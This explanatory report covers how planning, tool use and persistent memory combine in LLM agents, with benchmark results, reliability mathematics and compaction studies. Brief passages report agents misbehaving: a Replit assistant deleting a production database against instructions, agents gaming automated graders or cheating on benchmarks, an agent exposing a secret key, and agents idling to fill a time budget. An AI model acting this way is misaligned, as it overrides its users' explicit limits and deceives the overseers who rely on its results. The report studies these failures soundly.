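# How soon planning, memory and tool use will combine into autonomous AI agents, and what dangers the combination may bring

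## What an autonomous agent is made of and what is being forecast

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly runs a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent can also edit a file, send an email or buy a ticket. Most accounts of agents include three parts besides the model: planning, lasting memory, and tools that act on the world. Developers first combined all three in widely used software in the spring of 2023, and many companies now sell such products. Researchers disagree about how soon agents will run on their own for days at a time, and about how much harm they could do by then.

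A language model on its own assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text, written P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). It draws one token, adds it to the passage and repeats. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, call such a model stateless, because no information carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages only because the software around it sends them again each time. The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take into account at once. A model also outputs only text, so if it produces the words "your appointment is booked", no booking has been made unless another program used its output to make one.

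That other program is the scaffold, or harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness writes the prompts, interprets the answers, calls the tools, tracks the task's progress, and repeats the cycle without a person prompting each step.

### One task through the loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a dental check-up for next week. The scaffold assembles a first prompt from the request, a list of available tools (a calendar, a web browser, an email account) and any notes from earlier sessions, such as the name of the clinic. The model first writes a plan: find free hours, look for matching slots on the clinic's site, book one, and enter it in the calendar. It then writes a tool call, a line in a fixed format requesting the calendar entries for Monday to Friday. The scaffold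 recognises the format, queries the calendar and adds the result to the text, showing that Tuesday afternoon and Thursday morning are free.

The scaffold then calls the model again with this longer text. The next tool call opens the clinic's booking page, which shows no openings on Tuesday and one on Thursday, with an unfamiliar dentist. The plan did not allow for that, so the agent adds a step and asks the user, who says any dentist is fine. The agent books the slot, saves a note of this preference, and creates the calendar entry. When the model replies without a tool call, the scaffold ends the loop. Six months later, a new session can start with the note already in the prompt, so the agent need not ask about the dentist again.

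Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, write the cycle as

input → [memory → planning → tool use → observation]ₙ → solution,

where the bracket repeats n times. Each round's output becomes part of the next round's input, which makes long tasks expensive. In the simplest case, where every round adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold resends everything, 20 rounds require the model to process 210,000 tokens and 40 rounds require 820,000. Real scaffolds cut the bill by summarising old material or reusing earlier computation, at some risk of dropping a detail that matters later.

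For an agent, planning means breaking a goal into steps, ordering them and revising them as results come in. Sumers and colleagues divide the choice of each action into proposing candidates, evaluating them and selecting one, which the agent then executes. Some early agents proposed only one action and took it.

Tool use means acting through software such as a code interpreter, a browser or an email account. Much more is at stake with some tools than with others. A search engine retrieves information, but an email may reach its recipient before anyone has checked it.

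Persistent memory is information that an agent stores and can use in later sessions. The note about dentists is an example: it is a line of text in a file, and saving it doesn't change the model. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. In the strict sense, it requires changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues described learning by changing weights as slower and more resource-intensive than learning by storing text. They considered it significantly riskier for an agent to rewrite its own code than to save facts or experiences, because rewriting code can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

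A system has open-ended autonomy when it pursues broad goals for days or longer, choosing its own subgoals without a person directing each stage. Running a clinic's appointments for a year, with instructions to bring in more patients, would qualify, but booking a check-up would not.

### Where the three-part description came from

The design is older than language models. In the early 1970s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described problem solving with rules that pair a condition with an action. In their thermostat example, one rule turns the furnace on if it is off and the temperature is below 70 degrees. Later systems, of which Soar is the standard example, added a working memory, several long-term stores and a repeating decision cycle. Sumers and colleagues note that these "cognitive architectures" lost favour in AI partly because they needed many hand-written rules and a world that logic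 could describe. A language model relaxes both requirements, because it can suggest a sensible action where nobody has written a rule. The framework that Sumers and colleagues propose keeps the memory, the set of actions and the decision cycle, and puts a language model at the centre. A few months earlier, in June 2023, Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, had published a simpler version in which a model acts as controller and is combined with planning, memory and tool use.

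Working prototypes were already circulating by then. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, posted Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. Kahn's (2023) *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* describes programs of this type as connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 to LangChain, a tool for linking prompts in sequence, and to a database that served as memory. Days after Auto-GPT appeared, Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture investor who did not consider himself a software developer, released BabyAGI. His original version did not carry out its own tasks, but other developers had added that ability by mid-April. BabyAGI planned a whole series of actions at once, while most earlier agents chose only the next one. LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* attributed this difference to BabyAGI being meant for longer tasks. Both projects used existing models and ordinary software;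 Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* noted at the time that neither had trained a new model.

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI mostly failed at long tasks. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) gives the example of a seven-day meal plan. GPT-4 could usually write a reasonable to-do list and sometimes finish a few items, but small early mistakes grew into larger ones. One reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing the first task without ever reaching the second. In Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, a reviewer asked for a company home page, and Auto-GPT wrote generic, invented copy without asking anything about the company. It also tried to use abilities it had made up. Most users had given up on both programs by the end of 2023.

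The main change afterwards was in the model. StackBlitz, a software company, tried in early 2024 to build a product that would write a complete app from one request, but dropped the idea because the models' code was not accurate enough. Its developers tried newer models later that year, and the product, Bolt.new, worked. This is one chief executive's recollection, but it fits the wider pattern Understanding AI describes, in which companies put a growing share of training into reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and gets feedback on whether it succeeded, so it practises recovering from its own errors.

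Products that combine planning, memory and tool use are now common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agent products as of the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. To qualify, a product had to pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and be able to change things on a computer. Persistent memory was not required, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer assistants that keep information from one conversation for use in another.

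### Three questions inside one forecast

"When will there be autonomous agents?" can mean at least three things: when engineers will be able to connect a model to planning, memory and tools, when the connected system will work reliably, or when people will give it open-ended autonomy. Forecasters often switch between these questions, and the answers may be years apart.

Engineers had largely worked out how to connect the parts of an agent by April 2023. Connecting them has since become easier, and 20 of the 30 products in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into agents. But little followed from that early success. *On AutoGPT*, a post from the same spring on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged complaints about loops and distraction, called the loops easy enough to fix, and predicted rapid improvement. Improvement did come, but only after the original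 programs had lost most of their users. A working demonstration in 2023 showed that the parts could be connected, not that a dependable assistant would be ready by the end of that year.

Reliability remains in dispute, partly because people use the word for different measures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate it from average success. To calculate outcome consistency, one of their twelve measures, they run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that each succeed 80% of the time can therefore score differently. An agent that completes the same 80% of tasks on every attempt scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36.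 An ordinary benchmark rates them equally, but a user can learn which tasks to delegate only if the agent is of the first kind.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. This is evidence against inferring reliability from capability, but it is weaker evidence about the present, since the models they tested predate those now at the frontier. Some of their measures also reward an agent for taking the same actions in the same order each time, which matters to auditors but, as they concede, may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two criteria on which even a very consistent agent could do badly. These are recoverability, roughly whether the system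 can recover from a failure, and governability, roughly whether people can keep it under control.

Open-ended autonomy depends on human decisions as well as on technology. Nearly all the products in the index run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), but they differ widely in how much they do unsupervised. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet browser, once prompted, acted without giving the user a way to step in. Business platforms often keep a person closely involved while the agent is being built, then let it run whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Companies and users can therefore grant agents autonomy before they are reliable enough to justify it, as Auto-GPT's users did, or withhold it long after they have become reliable.

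The labels L1 to L5 add to the confusion because two scales use them for different things. Staufer and colleagues' levels describe the user's role, from operator at L1 to observer at L5, and they place browser agents at L4 to L5. The levels in *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describe technical maturity, and the highest calls for agents that generate their own goals and accumulate a group memory across generations. A browser agent that fills in a form while its user watches is therefore at L5 on the first scale but far below L5 on the second. Even L5 on the first scale does not imply open-ended autonomy, because the task may take only five minutes.

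### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Forecasting danger also requires distinguishing a system's capability, meaning what it is able to do, from its propensity, meaning how likely it is to do it. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Any program with the right permissions can delete a database, but it was worrying that the assistant did so when it should not have.

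A capability score therefore does not establish how a system will behave, and good behaviour so far does not show what it could do. Rabanser and colleagues come close to measuring propensity when they count broken rules separately from task success. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in one task out of a hundred still scores 0.99, so they do not average safety into the overall reliability score. The measure does not distinguish a mistake from a settled tendency, and they did not test agents against deliberate attack.

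A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused or misdirected it, such as running a cyberattack unaided. Kahn warned in April 2023, when agents were at the prototype stage, that programs able to write and execute code could run cyberattacks or fraud schemes. An emergent capability is an ability that a whole system has but its parts lack, or that the parts' separate scores did not predict. Researchers dispute how often apparent cases are real. Staufer and colleagues hold that safety-critical behaviour arises from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model's capabilities. If they are right, a developer who tests only the model can miss such behaviour. Only four of the 30 products they examined had a published safety report specific to the agent.

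## Planning and acting with tools over many steps

Until 2022, most researchers studied language models' reasoning and acting separately. A model given a chain-of-thought prompt writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but it cannot look anything up, so an early false fact can make the later steps wrong. Other systems had models choose actions without writing down their reasons. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two by letting a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations.

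At each step, an agent's context contains everything it has seen and done so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. ReAct adds one more action, writing a thought. The thought is added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and every later choice depends on it, but it changes nothing in the outside world. It might contain a plan, a note on progress or a reason to change course. For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model one to six handwritten examples and did no training.

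One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. An agent that wrote no thoughts failed to register that the sink held no pepper shaker and kept issuing impossible commands. ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On questions that required several Wikipedia articles, it did slightly worse than chain of thought (27.4% correct against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning accounted for 16% of failures with chain of thought and 47% with ReAct. In many of ReAct's reasoning failures, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, as Auto-GPT would a few months later.

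It is unclear how much of the gain came from the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the results to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test problem, and reports that even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt them. If so, the model was imitating a particular solution from the prompt, and its success was poor evidence of a general ability to plan. The objection applies less to newer agents, because they learn much of the skill in training instead of from the prompt.

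*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early step in that direction. The model learned which tool to call, when to call it, what inputs to supply and how to use the result. Its tools included a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar, and people supplied only a handful of demonstrations for each. The model then inserted possible calls into ordinary text and was trained on those whose results made the following words easier to predict. For example, a calculator call just before the answer to a sum would be kept, but a calendar call there would not. This method selects calls that help predict existing text, whereas an agent needs to choose calls that help it complete a task.

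In reinforcement learning, a program scores the result of each attempt at a task, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The program might run software tests or compare a number with the known answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that developers could previously train finished models only on human demonstrations, which become too expensive for very long tasks. An automatic score removes the need for these demonstrations.

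### From text to action

To write a tool call like those in the dental booking, a model needs a description of the tool. The developer supplies this description, which gives the tool's name, purpose and required inputs. For a calendar tool, the inputs might be a start date and an end date. The scaffold checks every call against the description. If the model left out the end date, the scaffold returns an error message, and the model can try again. Because the scaffold carries out the calls, it can also refuse one or ask the user first.

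Code execution is a tool call whose input is a program. To rename fifty files, an agent could make fifty separate calls or write one short loop. With the loop, the model makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to make a mistake, but a mistake in the loop may affect all fifty files.

Much software has no convenient interface for other programs, so an agent must use the screen as a person would. The scaffold takes a screenshot, the model responds with keystrokes or a click at specific coordinates, and the scaffold carries these out and takes another screenshot. In tests for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, the software paused for three seconds after each action. A pop-up that moves during such a pause can make the agent click on the wrong thing. Some models can send several actions at once, which saves time, but the later actions are then based on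 an older screenshot.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) saves developers from connecting every agent to every tool separately. Without a common standard, linking ten agents to twenty programs could take 200 pieces of software. MCP requires only one server per program, which lists the available tools and carries out calls from any agent that follows the protocol. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a typical combination, in which an MCP server inside a virtual computer handles clicking, typing and dragging, while the agent can also run text commands to inspect files or process long documents. The protocol doesn't make the model any better at choosing among these tools.

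### Computer-use benchmarks in late 2026

On short tasks, agents now do better than people. OSWorld-Verified contains 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and gentic.news gives the human success rate as 72.4%. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the best system had reached 90.2% by August 2026. Most tasks involve only one or two applications, and people took a median of about two minutes per task on the original version.

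*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a written guide, finding the right amounts among untidy receipts, matching them to bank records, looking up an employee number in an old report, and revising the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. A program grades the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, while full completion requires all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, uses full completion in its chart.

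| Benchmark | System | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline subset) | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (modified) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The Opus 4.8 result dates from the benchmark's release in June 2026, and the other OSWorld 2.0 results in the table come from a later list kept by Steel.dev. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run, so the doubling from 20.6% to 41.7% may overstate or understate the real gain. OpenAI also reported faster work, with GPT-6 Astra taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional work, Snorkel AI lists the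 newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, at 47.5% and 46.9%. That test relies less on the screen, since only about a third of its public tasks mainly use graphical software.

In the June results, completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of the plotted models finished any task longer than 163 minutes. Partial scores stayed high throughout. For example, an agent could do most of an expense claim correctly and still submit one that the employer would have to send back.

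### The arithmetic of long tasks

The simplest explanation for this decline is that every step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

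Repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the agent that gets 99% of steps right catches and fixes half its mistakes before they do damage, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 61%. The table below also includes 318 steps, the average number of tool calls that Claude Opus 4.7 made per task on *OSWorld 2.0* when it acted one call at a time.

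| Success per step | 100 steps | 318 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 4% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 20% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 73% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from solving pⁿ = s for n, which gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", arguing that errors compound over a long output. Sinha and colleagues emphasise that a small gain per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer. Progress can therefore seem to be stalling on short benchmarks while it continues on long tasks.

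Both readings depend on assumptions that don't hold for real tasks. Many steps can go wrong without harm, and failures tend to cluster. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one task in a million. It actually completed a fifth of them, so some tasks evidently suited it much better than others.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. In this model an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a human expert would need for the task. The chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

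S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where t is the human time for the task and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also implies that higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon would be about 42 seconds. These times measure human work, and the agent itself may be faster or slower.

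Ord fitted this curve to data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and it matched about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times. For the agent with the 8-hour horizon, METR's ratio would give an 80% horizon of 80 minutes to 2 hours, instead of 2.6 hours.

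In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a later analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). λ sets the overall scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the same 8-hour horizon implies roughly 73 minutes at 80% and only 25 seconds at 99%. But on tasks longer than 8 hours, the agent would do better than a constant hazard predicts.

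The 99% figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's curve fits slightly better than the flexible one and gives 99% horizons about twenty times longer, and Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". The constant-hazard model is still a useful rough guide for success rates between about 20% and 80%, but it is not a sound basis for deciding whether an agent can run a payroll without supervision.

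### Do later steps get harder?

A falling hazard on the curve can't establish that an agent which has survived the difficult start of a task is likely to finish, because the curve compares different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the hazard within every task is constant. Average success is then about 36% on 8-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks, whereas the squaring rule would predict 13% on the 16-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

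Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that, under standard assumptions, a curve with k below 1 is compatible even with a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs can help distinguish the cases. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, its failures come mainly from differences between tasks, but if its results on the same task vary, chance events during the run matter more. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, the estimates for several leading models pointed to a rising hazard. That result disappeared for some selections of tasks, and it assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be alone.

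Zhao then tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the previous result by one given number and added another. The model received every number and the full procedure, so it had nothing to plan. Zhao ran 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, using the open model Qwen3-8B. When the chain had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got all 24 right, but when the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain, only 573 runs did. The accuracy of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 31.5 percentage points when its chains grew from 48 steps to 96.

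The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause, although on Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct result at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, the error rate fell back to about that of a short chain. The experiment shows that a step's difficulty can depend on where it occurs, but it tested small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a leading agent working on a desktop.

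An agent's own mistakes can also make later steps harder. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched many five-letter words to numbers. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the task tested only execution. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

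To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the researchers added more wrong answers, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a page full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

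A rising error rate can greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a long task. If the error rate is 1% per step for the first 50 steps and 2% for the next 50, the chance of completing all 100 is 22%, compared with 37% if the rate stayed at 1%. Assuming a constant error rate would therefore be too optimistic for an agent that reads its own earlier mistakes and can't correct them.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training directs models toward success rather than plausible continuation, or that the models ignore their old answers, which their written reasoning never referred back to. Removing the old turns also helped models without such training, but telling them to check their work did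 not fully solve the problem. Reasoning also made far longer tasks possible. When asked to add up the values of many words in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, while leading models that answered without reasoning first failed beyond about six.

Reasoning does not remove every problem with longer tasks. Zhao also used a Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on, and it still did worse on the opening steps of longer chains. A model may be unaffected by its past errors and still lose track of its position in a longer list.

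### How well agents recover

Newer models recover from mistakes better than early ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent from late 2023 with 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had just failed. The sample is small, but the result agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found in models trained to reason.

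In mid-2026, agents still rarely detected and repaired their own errors on long office tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that every model it analysed spent less than 7% of its activity on this. The agents left most tasks unfinished, often because they had skipped a final check, so the low figure probably reflects overlooked mistakes rather than a lack of mistakes to repair.

A scaffold can supply some of the missing checks. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day run in which an agent reproduced a published result about training AI models while a person checked in once a day. Before the agent used computing time or recorded a conclusion, a separate session of the model reviewed the plan and the evidence. The reviewer had not seen the earlier conversation, so it could not be misled by errors there. In 30 reviews it found 7 critical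 problems. Nijkamp and colleagues present the run as proof that such a system can work, but they did not run the same project without reviews, so it is unknown how much the reviews contributed to the success.

Frequent checks make long tasks easier to complete. If a reviewer reliably catches errors every 20 steps and the agent can redo the faulty part, the agent only needs to get 20 steps right in a row, even in a 100-step task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will do that in 82% of attempts. So agents can complete long projects well before their individual steps are nearly perfect, provided that someone or something can tell when a part is wrong.

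### Planning when feedback is slow or vague

Sinha and Zhao both found that models could fail to carry out a plan they were given. In most failures on *OSWorld 2.0*, agents clicked, typed and wrote code competently but forgot conditions the user had stated, missed messages that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked. Keeping a plan up to date seems to be a separate skill from carrying one out, and weakness at it seems to limit models more as they get better at individual actions.

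Few experiments isolate planning as cleanly as the running-total task isolates execution. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) measured one part of planning, how well agents plan their use of time. They asked agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. When asked to work sixteen times as long on the same task, Astra worked about twelve times as long and Fable only about twice as long. Swapping the two models' scaffolds left most of the gap, so the gap comes mainly from the models.

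Good timing doesn't prove good planning, however. In 14 of 158 Astra runs whose transcripts could be classified, the agent appeared to finish and then waited for the time to run out. Fable may have stopped early because it had nothing useful left to do. Its working time followed the requested time much more closely on open-ended tasks, where there was always something to improve.

Training explains part of the difference between executing and planning. Reinforcement learning needs a large number of attempts and a trustworthy score for each. A set of software tests that takes one minute can score 1,440 attempts a day on a single machine. A plan to bring more patients to a clinic may take six months to show results, and by then the season, a competitor's prices and a new bus route may have affected patient numbers too. Developers can run many simulated clinics, but the agent then learns what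 works in the simulation, which may not work in a real clinic. Even when the score is reliable, it is hard to tell from a single score after 300 actions which of them mattered.

A model trained with an automatic check also learns to satisfy the check, which may differ from the goal. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grading program looks only at the stops, an agent can earn full credit with a driving route. The reviewer in Nijkamp and colleagues' project caught a similar flaw, a way to pass the test without solving the problem. Automatic checks also miss harm they do not test for. One agent on *OSWorld 2.0* exposed a secret access key while successfully uploading a software project.

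Developers can automatically check some vaguer work. About 12% of the total score on *OSWorld 2.0* comes from a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context. The designers first tested these questions on right and wrong examples. Developers can also break a long project into parts with their own checks, which gives earlier feedback. Both methods require someone to know in advance what a good result looks like, which is often the hardest part of an open-ended goal.

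METR's data on long tasks have the same bias. As Ord notes, a program could score every task in the set, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR's researchers also saw agents struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for relevant information. Anyone who expects agents to run a clinic as soon as they can complete programming tasks of the same length assumes that developers will find a substitute for the feedback that software tests provide.

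## Memory that outlasts a session

An agent that ran a clinic for a year would also have to remember what happened during that year. Because the model is stateless, what the agent learns on Monday can affect its work on Tuesday only if the scaffold stores it and later puts it back in the prompt. Scaffolds do this in several ways, each of which loses different information. To compare them, suppose an agent spends two months rebuilding a clinic's booking website. On the first day, the owner tells it to leave the billing code alone. The agent also discovers, after several crashes, that the page listing patients works only if it loads 50 names at a time.

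### The context window

During the first session, both facts sit in the context window word for word, so the agent doesn't need to look them up. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with context windows ranging from 400,000 tokens to about a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 English words.

Long contexts are expensive, and models use them unevenly. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) cites earlier findings that models overlook material in the middle of a long text and perform worse as the text grows. An agent could therefore stop following the owner's instruction about billing while the instruction is still in the window. The next session starts with an empty window.

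### Summaries of earlier work

Long tasks often fill the context window before they are finished. The usual remedy is compaction. When the window is 90–95% full, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the old text with the summary. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this. Each summary requires another model call over a large part of the window, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) puts the delay at several seconds. The greater risk is that the summary omits something, because the agent can't tell from the summary alone that anything is missing.

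Salle and colleagues forced agents to compact at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, on three sets of long tasks. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that compacted regularly. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower when it compacted early. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published AI research, it scored about 0.60 when it compacted late and 0.38 when it compacted earliest.

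The agents' scores held up better than their record of the rules. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code, and the prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping or adapting the original instead of writing a new program. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the fifteenth 2.41. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule did not come back. The scaffold's instructions had explicitly required the summaries to include constraints that should persist. The number of missing rules also varied widely between models. Salle and colleagues counted an average of 0.51 per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents cheated, but the missing rules don't explain why, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

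An agent can keep scoring well after losing its rules because its progress is saved in files it can reread, while the rules were only in the conversation. The same pattern appeared in 44 coding sessions with human users, where summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. On the booking site, the agent would probably remember that patients must be able to cancel online, but could well forget about the billing code.

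A scaffold can protect such rules by storing them outside the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether users' side conditions survive compaction, using 750 cases for each method, and proposes a separate program to extract and store those conditions. Copying the user's first message into every new context would be simpler, but it would miss any rule the user added later.

Summaries also leave out the reasons for decisions. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) found that Claude Code often reversed an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary didn't include the explanation. The booking agent's summary might record that the patient page loads 50 names at a time, but not that this limit prevents crashes. If someone asked it a week later to make the page faster, the agent could raise the limit to 5,000 and bring the crashes back.

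A summary can also contain too much. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and finds that most call for decisions and next steps. The model's guess about what to do next then enters the summary, where the agent can't distinguish it from an observation. Most failed runs in the study followed a specific entry in the summary. The paper proposes checking each entry against the full history just before the scaffold discards that history, and deleting entries that nothing in it supports.

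### Notes and files

Files survive both compaction and the end of a session, so an agent can write down what it will need and read it when it next starts. In the ten-day research project that Nijkamp and colleagues describe, the agent's context was emptied 47 times, and each time it resumed from files. It first read a short checkpoint of the current state, then the user's standing decisions, the plan, the open questions and the running experiments. It rewrote the checkpoint in place to keep it short, and added events to a journal that it never rewrote. If the journal was newer than the checkpoint, the agent trusted the journal. The checkpoint named the source file for every number, so a later session could check it.

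Reading and maintaining such files takes up part of every session, and the agent may still break a written rule. One session run by Nijkamp and colleagues was supposed to monitor a long computing job but ended early, which could leave the machines idle. The agent added a rule against this to the instructions for all later sessions, but it happened again. The problem stopped only after a change to the scaffold prevented sessions from ending while their jobs were running.

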